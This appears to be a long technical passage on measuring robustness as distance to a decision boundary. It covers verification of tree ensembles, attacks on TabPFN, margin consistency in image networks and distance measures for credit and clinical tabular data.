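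An input reaches one leaf in each tree of an ensemble, and the decision flips when the combined score of those leaves falls on the other side of the cut-off. An input can reach a given set of leaves only if their boxes all overlap, so the boundary distance is the distance to the nearest overlap whose leaves give the opposite decision. A hundred trees with eight leaves each have 8¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, combinations of leaves, so no program can try them all.

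Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program in 2016. A 0-or-1 variable represents each threshold test, and further variables mark which leaf each tree uses. Constraints keep the tests consistent with each other, so a value that is at most 10 must also be at most 12. The scores of the chosen leaves must add up to a total that gives the other decision, and the solver minimises the distance. The answer is exact, but Kantchelian and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. Other complete tools, including VeriGB, use solvers for logical formulas and are subject to the same computational hardness.

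### Chen and colleagues' clique method

Chen and colleagues turn the search into a graph problem. They draw a dot for each leaf that the input can reach within the radius and join two dots if their boxes overlap. A clique is a set of dots that are all joined to each other. If a clique has one leaf from every tree, some input reaches all of its leaves, because boxes that overlap in pairs also share a common point. On each feature, the interval with the highest lower end overlaps the interval with the lowest upper end, so a value between those two ends lies in every interval.

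Listing all of these cliques gives the exact answer, but this takes too long when the number of features and the number of trees are both large. For larger models, the method splits the trees into groups of two to four and lists the cliques only within each group. It then takes the most damaging clique from each group and adds up their scores, without checking whether cliques from different groups overlap. This can exaggerate what an attacker could achieve, so the resulting distance is a lower bound on the exact one. Merging groups and repeating the procedure tightens the bound, and the user can stop at any point.

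In the three-tree example, treating each tree separately suggests that the attacker can make two trees vote wrong, so the method can't certify the decision. Grouping the first two trees shows that they never both vote wrong on the same input. The third tree's nearest threshold is 17, far out of the attacker's reach, so at most one of the three votes can be wrong and the decision is certified.

The table shows results for boosted trees from four of the nine tests. Every feature is scaled from 0 to 1, and distance is the largest change in any single feature. HIGGS contains simulated particle collisions, and webspam contains web pages. The distances are averages over 500 cases, except the exact figure for HIGGS, which is an average over 50.

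| Data | Upper bound from an attack | Exact distance | Clique lower bound | Time per case, exact | Time per case, clique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.221 | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.064 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
| HIGGS | 0.015 | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.29 s |
| Webspam | 0.027 | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47.2 s | 0.404 s |

The clique method was more than 3,000 times faster than the integer program on HIGGS, and its bound was about four fifths of the exact value. On the two medical datasets the integer program took well under a tenth of a second, so there is no reason to use a bound for models of that size. Letting all of the integer program's 0-or-1 variables take fractional values gives a simpler lower bound, but it averaged only 0.064 for breast cancer and 0.015 for diabetes, less than a third of the exact distances, and saved little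 time on the largest models.

The attack's upper bounds were close for breast cancer but about 35 times too large for webspam, so relying on the attack alone would have made the spam filter seem far more robust than it is. Attacks have trouble with trees because small changes to the input usually leave the score unchanged. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) avoids this problem with an attack that moves between leaves. This attack starts from any input that receives the other decision, then repeatedly changes the leaf of one tree so that the input moves closer to the original while keeping that decision. On a model of handwritten digits with 200 trees for each of ten classes, it found distances 2.07 times the exact minimum in 0.24 seconds, compared with 375 seconds for the integer program. Three other attacks found distances 4, 8 and 14 times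 the minimum.

The clique method also works for boxes that are not centred on the input. An analyst can let one feature take any value, hold the others fixed and check whether the decision ever changes. Krishnan and colleagues tried a range of cholesterol values in the PREVENT equations. For a tree model, a verifier could instead prove the result for every possible value.

### Models that are easier to verify

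The norm affects how hard the exact distance is to compute. Under the largest-change norm, how far one feature moves doesn't limit the others. If no feature may move by more than 1, for example, income and job tenure can both move by 1. This makes the problem easy for boosted stumps, which are sums of trees with a single split each. Each stump uses only one feature, so the score is a sum of one contribution per feature. A program can find the worst value of each feature within its range, add up the contributions and check the sign. Zhang and colleagues credit Andriushchenko and Hein with showing in 2019 that the exact distance for such models can be computed in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. A traditional credit scorecard also adds up points for bands of single features, so its exact distance under this norm is just as easy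 to compute.

If distance is the sum of the changes, features compete for the same budget. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2024) proves that the problem is then NP-hard (at least as hard as the NP-complete problems) even for stumps. The proof builds models in which moving a feature across its threshold uses as much of the budget as it adds to the score. Suppose three features use 3, 5 and 6. If the decision flips at a score of 11 and the budget is 11, the attacker can flip it by moving the second and third features. If both numbers are 10, no combination works, because the highest score the attacker can reach within the budget is 9. In these models, finding out whether a flip exists means deciding whether some of the numbers add up exactly to the target, which is a classic NP-hard problem. A scorecard with a dozen features is still small enough to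 solve, but the difficulty grows quickly with more.

Another approach is to train the model so that its robustness is easy to check. Calzavara et al. (2023) require thresholds on the same feature in different trees to be more than twice the budget apart. A change within the budget can then move a feature across a threshold in only one tree, so the conflict in the three-tree example can't occur. For each tree, the verifier finds the smallest change that flips its prediction. It then combines the smallest of these changes until a majority of trees flip.

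Suppose five trees vote and the three easiest to flip require input changes of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The combined change is 0.9 when measured by the largest change, 1.07 by Euclidean length and 1.7 by the sum. An attacker limited to a total change of 1 can therefore flip the decision under the largest-change norm but not under the other two.

They tested this on two image datasets, a malware dataset and webspam, none of them from credit or medicine. For forests of 101 trees trained on handwritten digits, their verifier settled every test case in a total of 129 seconds. An existing verifier for ordinary forests left 166 cases undecided even with ten minutes for each. Accuracy usually fell by no more than 3 percentage points, but with the larger forests and budgets it dropped from 98% to 88% on the malware data and from 94% to 85% on webspam. They also found that ordinary forests tend to reuse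 the same thresholds on a few important features, so a credit model that relies heavily on one feature, such as debt-to-income ratio, might lose more accuracy than most. The guarantee holds only up to the budget chosen before training.

The 2024 work extends the idea to boosted trees, which add up scores instead of counting votes. This makes an attacker's choice harder, because the smallest input change that alters a tree's output may barely move the total score. Under the largest-change norm, the verifier takes the most damaging leaf within reach in each tree and adds up the effects, in time proportional to the size of the model. For other norms, Calzavara and colleagues use a method that is fast if distances are rounded to a coarse grid. Rounding in the cautious direction can produce false alarms, but the method never misses an attack that changes the model's prediction.

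### Robustness distributions

An average distance, like those in the table for boosted trees, doesn't show how many cases lie close to the boundary. Suppose one model has four test cases, all 1 unit from the boundary, while another has three at 0.1 and one at 3.7. Both averages are 1, but a change of 0.5 can flip three of the second model's decisions and none of the first's.

To build a robustness distribution, an analyst finds the smallest budget for each test case at which some change makes the model's answer wrong. Cases that are already wrong count as zero. The distribution is a curve that gives, for each budget, the share of cases whose smallest budget is no larger. Its height at a budget of zero is the ordinary error rate. At any other budget, one minus the height is the robust accuracy, the share of cases still classified correctly after the worst change within that budget.

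If the distances come from attacks, the curve may be too low and make the model look more robust than it is. If they are lower bounds from a verifier, the curve may be too high and make the model look less robust. The true curve must lie between the two, and they coincide when the distances are exact.

### When a failed attack flatters a model

*Investigating Local Robustness of TabPFN on Small Numerical Binary Classification Tasks* (Scholten, 2026) compares TabPFN 2.0 with logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which both have flat decision boundaries. TabPFN is a neural network for tables of data that its developers trained once on a large collection of synthetic tables. A user gives it labelled cases and a new case, and it predicts the new case's label without further training. The study is a bachelor's thesis from Leiden University, not a peer-reviewed paper, but it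 reports the counts behind its main comparison.

The main test used the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which describe tumours by 30 measurements and label them benign or malignant. The attack took 20 small steps in the direction that most increased the model's error, and repeated this from ten random starting points. At every step, it kept the change in each measurement within a budget, given in standard deviations. The table gives the number of successful attacks among 142 test cases, excluding those the attacked model already misclassified.

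| Budget | Direct attacks that fooled TabPFN | Direct attacks that fooled logistic regression | Share of the latter that TabPFN also got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12 | 39 | 94.9% |
| 0.5 | 24 | 94 | 96.8% |
| 0.75 | 42 | 122 | 95.9% |
| 1 | 56 | 133 | 97.0% |

Direct attacks overstated TabPFN's robustness. At a budget of 0.5, they fooled it 24 times, compared with 94 times for logistic regression. But when Scholten gave TabPFN the 94 altered inputs that had fooled logistic regression, it misclassified 91 of them. It had misclassified at most three of those cases before they were altered, so changes within the budget could flip its prediction in at least 88 cases. The direct attacks had missed most of these.

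The original comparison unfairly favored TabPFN. For logistic regression, the attack measures robustness exactly because the gradient points to the worst possible change. For TabPFN, the same attack gives only an upper bound on each distance, and here the bound was far too high. With transferred examples, TabPFN's apparent advantage disappeared, and its robustness distribution was close to those of the two linear models. This does not show that TabPFN is less robust than they are.

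Scholten repeated the test on four other datasets with a weaker, single-step attack. On spam emails, TabPFN again misclassified more than 96% of the examples made for the linear models. On radar data, the share was 31% to 46% at the smallest budget and more than 80% at the largest. On the remaining two datasets, too few attacks succeeded on one model or another to support a firm conclusion. Djilani and colleagues had already found that examples made for tree models sometimes fool TabPFN more often than direct attacks do.

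The thesis also contains an easily checked sign that an attack is failing. On one synthetic dataset, the attack's success rate sometimes fell as the budget grew. The true worst-case rate can't fall, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does.

A verifier would determine how robust TabPFN is, but Scholten considers that existing verifiers need too much computation for large networks of this type and leaves the task to future work. The thesis therefore gives only upper bounds on TabPFN's distances, and a better attack could lower these bounds again.

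## When do distance and probability disagree?

In logistic regression, distance to the decision boundary and predicted probability rank cases in the same order, so an institution that already has the probabilities doesn't need distances to identify close calls. In trees and neural networks the two rankings can differ, and a case with a confident prediction may lie closer to the boundary than a case with an uncertain one.

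### Why logistic regression gives one ranking

In logistic regression, the dual norm of the gradient, g, is the same positive number for everyone, and the boundary distance is exactly

d(x) = |f(x)| / g.

On each side of the cut-off, distance and score margin rank cases identically. If Ann and Ben are both approved and Ann has the higher predicted probability, she also has the higher log-odds. Subtracting the cut-off's log-odds from both values and dividing both by g preserves the order, so Ann's distance is larger too. Each step is reversible, so a larger distance also implies a higher probability. For refused applicants, f is negative, and a lower probability means a larger distance.

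The result holds for any norm, because switching norms only replaces one g with another. But the norm must be the same for everyone, and every feature must be free to change. If a lender measured income on a wider scale for the self-employed, whose earnings are harder to document, it would use a different g for them, and the ranking could change.

When two applicants are on opposite sides of the cut-off, the one whose probability is closer to it can be farther from the decision boundary, because distance depends on the difference in log-odds. With a cut-off of 0.8, an approved applicant at 0.90 is 0.10 above it and a refused applicant at 0.65 is 0.15 below it. Their score margins, measured in log-odds from the cut-off, are 0.81 and −0.77, so the approved applicant is slightly farther from the boundary.

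*Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) proves the same relation for a cut-off of 0.5, using the cross-entropy loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the actual outcome.

Distance is still useful because it is measured in the units of the inputs. From a distance of 1.41 standard deviations, a reader can tell how large an error in income would be needed to reverse the approval, which a probability of 0.88 doesn't show. Distance also allows comparisons between models. If a second lender used f(x) = 3x₁ + 3x₂, an applicant with the same probability of 0.88 would be only 0.47 standard deviations from the boundary, a third of the distance under the original loan model.

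### Probabilities that crowd together near 1

Rounding probabilities can hide part of the ranking. Log-odds of 8 and 12 both round to a probability of 1.000, although in the loan model applicants with these log-odds are 5.66 and 8.49 from the boundary. Storing the log-odds avoids this problem. It occurs because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1, which is also why linearising the probability inflates distances.

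Networks with many classes lose more information when they convert logits into probabilities, because the softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 20 to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 100-class network's predictions for two photographs. The network's top probability was 1.0 for the first and 0.998 for the second, but it misclassified the second, ranking the true class 27th. Negative energy, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits, separated the photographs more clearly, at 32.49 and 14.08.

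The probabilities ranked this pair correctly but differed very little. Energy isn't a distance either, since adding 20 to every logit raises negative energy by 20 without moving the decision boundary. A credit model with a single log-odds output has no common logit level to lose when that output is converted to a probability.

### Equal probability, unequal distance

Suppose a lender sets minimums for income and job tenure and refuses anyone who falls below either. An applicant exceeds the two minimums by x₁ and x₂ standard deviations. For applicants who meet both, the score margin is f(x) = 2x₁x₂, with a cut-off probability of 0.5. The nearest refusal is at the closer minimum, so the boundary distance is the smaller of x₁ and x₂ under all three norms.

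| Applicant | Probability | Length of gradient | Linearised distance | Boundary distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.88 | 2.83 | 0.71 | 1 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.88 | 4.12 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| (4, 0.5) | 0.98 | 8.06 | 0.50 | 0.5 |

The applicants at (1, 1) and (2, 0.5) have the same probability of repayment, but the first is twice as far from refusal. The applicant at (4, 0.5) has a higher probability than the one at (1, 1) but is only half as far from refusal. Her high income makes repayment very likely, but a modest error in her job tenure would still get her refused.

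The linearised distance captures most of the difference because it divides by the size of the gradient, which is larger for the two applicants who barely meet the tenure requirement.

The rankings by distance and probability differ when the score falls faster on the way to the boundary for some people than for others. Nonlinearity alone doesn't cause this. If the original loan model passed x₁ + x₂ through the curve 3 tanh, applicants with equal scores would still be equally far from the boundary.

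Distance and probability disagree in the PREVENT equations, where the effect of blood pressure varies with age. According to the coefficients on MDCalc, each extra mmHg adds 0.0128 to a woman's log-odds at 65 and 0.0180 at 55. The 65-year-old in the statin example, with a risk of 4.3%, is 12 mmHg below the cut-off. A 55-year-old with the same risk would be just under 9 mmHg below it.

A decision tree can assign the same probability to cases at very different distances from the boundary. In the one-split income tree, all approved applicants have the same score, but one is €100 from the boundary and another is €58,000 away.

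### Margin consistency

Some models fall between logistic regression and the one-split tree, with score margins that rank distances well but imperfectly. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) calls a model margin-consistent if, for any two inputs, the one with the smaller output margin is also closer to the decision boundary. The output margin is the gap between the two highest logits, which equals |f(x)| when there are two classes and the cut-off is 0.5.

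A model is margin-consistent if cases closer to the decision boundary always have smaller output margins. This condition is provably necessary and sufficient for finding fragile decisions from the output alone. Suppose an institution wants to flag every case within a distance r of the boundary. If the model is margin-consistent, the institution can use the largest output margin among those cases as a threshold, since every case with a smaller margin must also be within r. If the model is not margin-consistent, some case A is closer to the boundary than another case B but has a larger output margin. For an r between their distances, any margin threshold that catches A also wrongly flags B.

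A limit on how fast the output can change doesn't guarantee margin consistency, because it rules out a large margin very close to the boundary but not a small margin far from it.

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 networks on small photographs. Of these networks, 19 had ten classes and 13 had a hundred. They estimated the distance from each of 10,000 test images to the decision boundary under the largest-change norm, using an attack that searches for the nearest boundary point. They compared rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of image pairs that both measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

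Tau was between 0.68 and 0.85 for thirty of the networks, so roughly 84% to 92% of pairs were in the same order. For the other two it was 0.43 and 0.28. The next test used the margin to find fragile images, those whose decision could flip without any colour value changing by more than 8 on a scale of 255. Success was measured by the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen fragile image has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen robust one (0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect). The AUROC was 0.93 to 0.98 for the thirty networks, and 0.83 and 0.67 for the two exceptions.

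Even with an AUROC this high, a threshold that caught 95% of the fragile images also flagged 12% to 33% of the robust ones in the thirty networks. In the two exceptions, it flagged more than 82%. For those two, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict distance from the main network's internal features, which raised the AUROC to 0.94 and 0.88.

All 32 networks had been trained to be robust, usually by including adversarial examples in training. Ngnawé and colleagues chose such networks because an ordinary image network can have a robust accuracy of zero at common perturbation budgets, which leaves no robust images to distinguish from fragile ones. They suggest that margin consistency arises when a network's internal features roughly preserve distances between nearby inputs, at least in directions that lead to the boundary.

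Being more robust didn't make a network more consistent. The network with a tau of 0.43 had a robust accuracy of 64%, among the highest in the test, while one with a robust accuracy of 19% had a tau of 0.83. All of these distances are upper bounds found by an attack, so a failed search would distort the comparison, as it did for TabPFN. To check for this, Ngnawé and colleagues compared the robust accuracy computed from their distances with the result of a standard set of attacks. The two differed by an average of 1.3 percentage points for the ten-class networks and 0.5 for the others.

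### One confident digit

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models* that a boosted-tree classifier's confidence is not a good indication of its robustness. Their verifier, VeriGB, translates the trees and the allowed input changes into a logical formula. A solver then searches for a change that flips the decision or a proof that none exists. They ran it on 200 handwritten digits and 860 traffic signs, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 1, 3 or 5 on a scale from 0 to 255. The models had up to 100 trees, and the solver had ten minutes per case.

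Einziger and colleagues' only evidence about confidence is a single image. A model was 95% confident that the digit was a 1, but after changes of at most 3 per pixel, it was 90% confident that it was a 7. This shows that high confidence doesn't guarantee robustness. To show that confidence is a poor guide to robustness in general, they would also need to report how often less confident decisions flipped, which they don't. Such an example could occur even if the tau between confidence and robustness were 0.8, since one pair in ten would still be in the wrong order.

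Results for five digit classifiers suggest that accuracy is a poor guide to robustness. Their accuracy was nearly the same, from 95.6% to 95.8%. With a perturbation budget of 1, VeriGB proved 53% of decisions robust for a model with 100 trees of depth 4, but only 27.5% for one with 18 trees of depth 20. For nearly all the rest, it found changes within that budget that altered the decision, so unfinished proofs don't explain the difference.

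### Does stability help to detect errors?

Fragility is different from error, and Ngnawé and colleagues warn that a fragile case can lie on either side of the boundary. Still, it seems plausible that a prediction that changes easily is more likely to be wrong. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested this idea on image classifiers.

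They altered each image in six mild ways: a two-degree rotation, increased brightness, increased contrast, added noise, blur and JPEG compression. A consistency score gave equal weight to how often the label stayed the same and how little the top probability changed. They then used AUROC to compare how well this score and the original top probability separated correct predictions from errors. Here AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen error.

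Across 201 evaluations, the consistency score did worse on average than plain confidence in every family of models. The clearest comparison used networks pretrained on ordinary photographs, in which Kalita and Singh trained only a new final layer. Consistency had an AUROC of 0.819 and confidence 0.876, a deficit of 0.057 (95% interval 0.043 to 0.073). Consistency also took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For networks trained from scratch on the target images, the deficit shrank to 0.016.

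A simple inequality explains much of this result. Let γ be the output margin and Δ the list of changes in the logits when the image is altered. For the label to flip, the winning class's loss plus a rival's gain must add up to at least γ. Two numbers a and b can add up to at most √2 times √(a² + b²), so a flip requires

γ ≤ √2 ‖Δ‖,

where ‖Δ‖ is the Euclidean length of Δ. A flip therefore depends on the original margin and on how far the logits move. The original output already contains the margin. Stability can help to detect errors only if wrong predictions move differently from right ones with the same original logits.

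Kalita and Singh sorted images into ten groups by margin and compared right and wrong predictions within each group. The size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515. Predictions flipped more often for images with small margins, but those predictions were already doubtful because of their margins.

Some errors were also very stable. One network classified only 63% of a set of retinal scans correctly, but its label stayed the same for 91% of the altered versions. This was partly because some diseases were rarer in the training data than in the test data, which made the network less likely to predict them.

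### When confidence is misled

Consistency detected errors better than the margin on images with heavy noise, where networks were far too confident. On four kinds of noise, its AUROC was 0.05 to 0.11 higher. Blurring was the most useful alteration because it partly removes noise, so a label that changes after blurring probably depended on the noise. Across 19 kinds of image damage, adding stability to confidence helped more when the network was more overconfident.

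The benefit of combining stability with confidence mostly depended on having labelled examples of similar damage. The gain on noisy images fell to 0.009 when Kalita and Singh fitted the combination on undamaged images, and to 0.002 when they fitted it on every kind of damage except noise. A hospital or lender facing a new kind of data problem would not have labelled examples of it yet.

Consistency also helped to detect adversarial examples. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 2 out of 255, consistency separated attacked from clean images with an AUROC of 0.83. Confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance, because the attack made the networks assign high confidence to wrong answers. An attacker who knew about the consistency check could evade it by searching for stable adversarial examples, which reduced the AUROC to 0.09 when each pixel could change by up to 4. But this attack changed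 only 6% of predictions, compared with 98% for an attack that did not try to evade the check.

### A certificate from the score margin

Kalita and Singh use the flip inequality to certify decisions without altering each new input. For each of 1,000 calibration images, they compute √2‖Δ‖ for each of the six alterations and keep the largest value. For a 5% error limit, they set the threshold at the 951st smallest of these 1,000 values. They certify the decision on a new image if its output margin exceeds the threshold.

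A certified image can flip only if its largest value is above the threshold. If the new image comes from the same population as the calibration images, its largest value is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,001, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. The method needs no labels.

The limit applies to the chance that an image is both certified and flips, not to the share of certified images that flip. On average, 23% of images were certified, so in principle more than a fifth of those could have flipped without breaking the guarantee. In practice, at most 0.3% of images in any of the 84 runs were certified and flipped. The share of images certified ranged from 1.2% to 63.5% across combinations of models and data.

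### What carries over to tables

All the evidence on margin consistency, confidence in boosted trees and error detection comes from images, so figures such as the 0.057 deficit don't carry over to credit or clinical tables. The flip inequality and the certificate still apply there because they use only the model's outputs. For a model with a single score margin f, the inequality simplifies, and an error can flip the decision only if it moves f by at least |f(x)|.

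A lender could simulate plausible errors in each of 1,000 past applications and record the largest change in f for each application. If the 951st smallest of these changes were 0.6, the lender could certify new applicants whose score margin is above 0.6 or below −0.6. The certificate would cover only the kinds of error, and the correlations between errors, that the lender had simulated.

Instability is harder to use as a sign of error in credit scoring than in image classification. A photograph rotated by two degrees still shows the same object, so a changed label suggests an error. But an applicant with €2,000 less income is a slightly worse risk, so a change from approval to refusal may be correct.

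Distance cannot improve the predictions of a model with strong calibration, because distance is computed from the same features as the probability. Real models fall short of strong calibration, so distance might improve their predictions, but an institution would have to check this against its own outcomes.

*A Fairness Analysis on Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (Tran, Dinh and colleagues, 2021) does use tabular data, including credit-card data, but its labels flip because of random noise. The paper studies a privacy method in which many models vote on a person's label, noise is added to the vote counts, and the resulting labels are used to train a final model. One setup has 150 voters and noise with a standard deviation of 50. By the paper's formula, the noise then has a 1.7% probability of reversing a unanimous vote between two labels, and a 44% probability of reversing a vote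 of 80 to 70.

Votes are more likely to split over people near the decision boundary, and Tran and colleagues identify distance to the boundary as an important factor in how much the noise harms the final model's predictions. This links closeness to the boundary with label flips in credit data, but it isn't evidence about mistakes in a person's entries, because the entries never change.

### Average distance and difficult cases

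Giraudon and colleagues object to measuring a model's robustness by average distance, because the average also depends on how difficult the test cases are. Suppose a lender tests the original loan model on two applicants with score margins of 1 and 3, both of whom repay. Their average Euclidean distance is 1.41. With two other applicants who repay and have margins of 3 and 5, the average is 2.83. The model looks twice as robust, although only the applicants have changed. Comparing two models on the same cases is fairer, but the result may still depend on whether those cases are mostly easy or mostly hard.

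The correction divides each distance by a measure of how easy the case is, then averages the results. For a loss of ℓ, this measure is −ln(e^ℓ − 1). In logistic regression with a cut-off of 0.5, it equals the score margin in favour of the correct answer, so the ratio is 1/g for every correctly classified case, or 0.71 for all four applicants in the example. Misclassified cases count as zero, so the final score is accuracy divided by g. Giraudon and colleagues propose this correction for neural networks, arguing that distance in those models grows roughly in proportion to the measure.

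The corrected score also has a weakness, because it depends on how confident the model is. Doubling both weights in the loan model gives f(x) = 2x₁ + 2x₂. The decision boundary doesn't move, so every decision and distance stays the same, but the corrected score falls from 0.71 to 0.35. A lender could mistake this for a loss of robustness when the model has only become more confident. The score is therefore safest for comparing models that are similarly well calibrated. A robustness distribution better shows how many decisions a given error could flip.

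### Which measure for which task?

A lender needs a calibrated probability to predict outcomes, for example when setting an interest rate. In the model with minimum requirements, the applicant at (1, 1) has a 12% chance of default and the one at (4, 0.5) has a 2% chance. Charging the second applicant more because she is closer to the boundary would be a mistake.

Probability is also the natural first choice for detecting errors. If the lender can review only one of these approvals for default risk, it should choose the applicant at (1, 1). Stability checks are worth trying when there is a specific reason to distrust the model's probabilities, such as a faulty instrument or suspected manipulation, but they should be relied on only if they detect errors better than probability does on past cases.

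If the lender can verify only one applicant's documents, however, it should choose the one at (4, 0.5). Overstating her job tenure by 0.6 standard deviations would have turned a refusal into an approval, whereas an error of that size could not have done so for the applicant at (1, 1). Distance is designed to find such fragile decisions. With logistic regression, the score margin ranks applicants in the same order without extra computation. With boosted trees or a neural network, the lender could compute exact distances for a few hundred cases and use the margin for the rest only if the two rankings largely agree on those cases.

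## What does distance mean for discrete and constrained inputs?

Most of the distances so far assume that a feature can take any value, regardless of the other features. Many entries in a loan application or a patient's record are more restricted. A job is one item from a list, late payments come in whole numbers, and a loan's instalment follows from its amount, interest rate and term. For such data, a distance is useful only if it is measured to a row that could occur. This distance often takes only a few values, so cases can tie, and the predicted probability helps to tell them apart.

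### Categories and counts

Models take numbers as input, so software usually turns a category into one column per possible value, with a 1 in the column that applies and 0 in the others. This is called one-hot coding. Suppose a lender's model adds 0.5 to the log-odds for nurses and 0.3 for clerks, and subtracts 0.3 for drivers. If an approved nurse has a score margin of 0.3, recording her as a driver would lower it by 0.8 and flip the decision, while recording her as a clerk would lower it by only 0.2.

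A search that treats the job columns as ordinary numbers finds a closer flip by making her 62.5% nurse and 37.5% driver. This brings the margin to zero at a Euclidean distance of 0.53, but the mixture isn't a valid input. The nearest real flip is 1.41 away. Every other change of job is also 1.41 away, so the distance doesn't measure how different two jobs are.

An attack on one-hot columns can also give someone two jobs at once, as *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) points out. The paper numbers the categories instead, which prevents this but imposes an order. If drivers are 1, clerks 2 and nurses 3, a driver is twice as far from a nurse as from a clerk only because of the numbering. *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2020) uses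 occupation as its example of a feature for which a meaningful distance is hard to define.

Late payments have an order, but their number must be whole. If the decision boundary is at 2.4 late payments, the formula puts an applicant with two at a distance of 0.4, although only a whole extra late payment can change the decision. Rounding the distance up to a whole number solves the problem for a single count but not for several discrete features, as a points score shows.

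### A points score

A points score, or risk score, is a list of yes/no conditions with small whole-number weights, and the total determines the decision. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) treats such scores as a special kind of decision tree. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for owning a home, 2 for at least two years in the same job and 2 for having a savings account, and approves anyone with at least 4 points. A total of 4 means a repayment probability of 0.80, and each extra point doubles the odds of repayment.

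| Total | Conditions met | Repayment probability | Decision | Conditions that must change to flip it | Relaxed Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | all three | 0.97 | approve | 2 | 0.73 |
| 5 | home and one other | 0.89 | approve | 1 | 0.24 |
| 4 | job and savings | 0.80 | approve | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | home only | 0.67 | refuse | 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | job or savings | 0.50 | refuse | 1 | 0.49 |
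| 0 | none | 0.20 | refuse | 2 | 0.97 |

An applicant with 4 or 5 points is refused if she loses any one of the conditions she meets. An applicant with 7 points is still approved after losing one, because she has at least 4 points left, but is refused after losing two.

The distances in the last column come from relaxing the problem so that each condition can take any numerical value. The linearised distance is then the gap between the score and 4 points, divided by the length of the weights, √(3² + 2² + 2²) = 4.12. For a homeowner with a steady job and no savings account, this gives 0.24. Moving that distance would change her values to 0.82 for the home condition, 0.88 for the job and −0.12 for the savings account, which no applicant can have. The relaxed distance also makes applicants with 4 points look much more fragile than those with 5, although both are one lost condition from refusal.

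The choice of norm still matters. The sum of the changes equals the number of conditions changed, and the Euclidean length is the square root of that number. The largest single change is 1 for every total in the table, so that norm gives the same distance for an applicant with 7 points as for one with 4.

Some yes/no conditions are also thresholds on a number, such as an age of at least 75 in Moshkovitz and colleagues' example. A count of conditions is then the same for someone just above the threshold and someone far above it, as with the score of the one-split income tree. Where the original values are available, it is better to measure distance on them.

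### Number of features changed

Itzhakev and colleagues argue that the number of features changed is particularly relevant for tabular data, because each change takes effort. They consider the Euclidean length of the change and the largest change to any single feature meaningful only if all features are numeric and share a scale.

Their tests on Twitter accounts show that the number of features changed and the Euclidean distance can rank attacks very differently. Attacks built on a substitute model changed about 7 of 115 features, while attacks that repeatedly query the target model changed about 103. Yet HopSkipJump, one of the query-based attacks, typically had a smaller Euclidean distance than most of the substitute-based ones. It spread a small total change over almost all the features.

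The count ignores the size of each change, so raising an income by €1 and raising it by €1 million both count as one change. The Sparse Explanation Value limits this problem by allowing each feature only one new value. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024) takes that new value from a reference, a typical case with the other decision. The Sparse Explanation Value is the smallest number of features that must change to the reference's values to flip the decision. In the paper's credit example, a model gives a high-risk rating to an applicant who rents her home, has a high-school education and wants to borrow more than $10,000. The reference owns a home. Changing renting to owning is enough for a low-risk rating, so the Sparse Explanation Value is 1.

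With p features there are 2ᵖ combinations of original and reference entries to consider, and the result depends on the reference. For one applicant in a FICO credit dataset, the result was 3 when the reference was the average of the opposite class, but 2 when the reference could shift slightly. Averages can also be unrealistic references. Sun and colleagues describe a 21-year-old who would need 15 years of credit history instead of 3, which would mean borrowing since age six.

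Because each feature has only one possible replacement, the Sparse Explanation Value can't be lower than the smallest number of features that must change to flip the decision. For a single decision tree, Sun and colleagues make the two numbers equal by placing a reference in every leaf with the opposite decision. They also prove that the value is 1 whenever some test on the person's path leads directly to such a leaf. In many small trees this will be true of most people, so the value will hardly distinguish between them.

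### Mixed distances

Mixed distances compare inputs that have both categorical and numeric features. A categorical feature contributes 0 if it stays the same and 1 if it changes, and a numeric feature contributes the size of its change divided by the feature's spread. Gower's distance uses the feature's range as the spread and averages the contributions. The heterogeneous Euclidean-overlap metric (HEOM) takes the square root of the sum of their squares.

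Suppose a lender uses four features: income, late payments, job and housing. Incomes span €100,000, and late payments run from 0 to 10. One counterfactual lowers an applicant's income by €10,000, adds one late payment and changes her job. The features contribute 0.1, 0.1, 1 and 0 respectively, so Gower's distance is 0.30 and HEOM is 1.01. The job change accounts for most of both. It counts as much as moving from the lowest income in the data to the highest, so a search under these distances will usually avoid changing categories.

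*ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022), a toolkit for auditing models, lets the user divide numeric differences by the range, the standard deviation or the mean absolute deviation. With a standard deviation of €10,000, a new job would count as much as €10,000 of income instead of €100,000. The choice of spread therefore determines how much a change of category counts relative to a change in a number, and an auditor should check whether that weighting makes sense. No choice of spread accounts for clerks confusing some categories more often than others.

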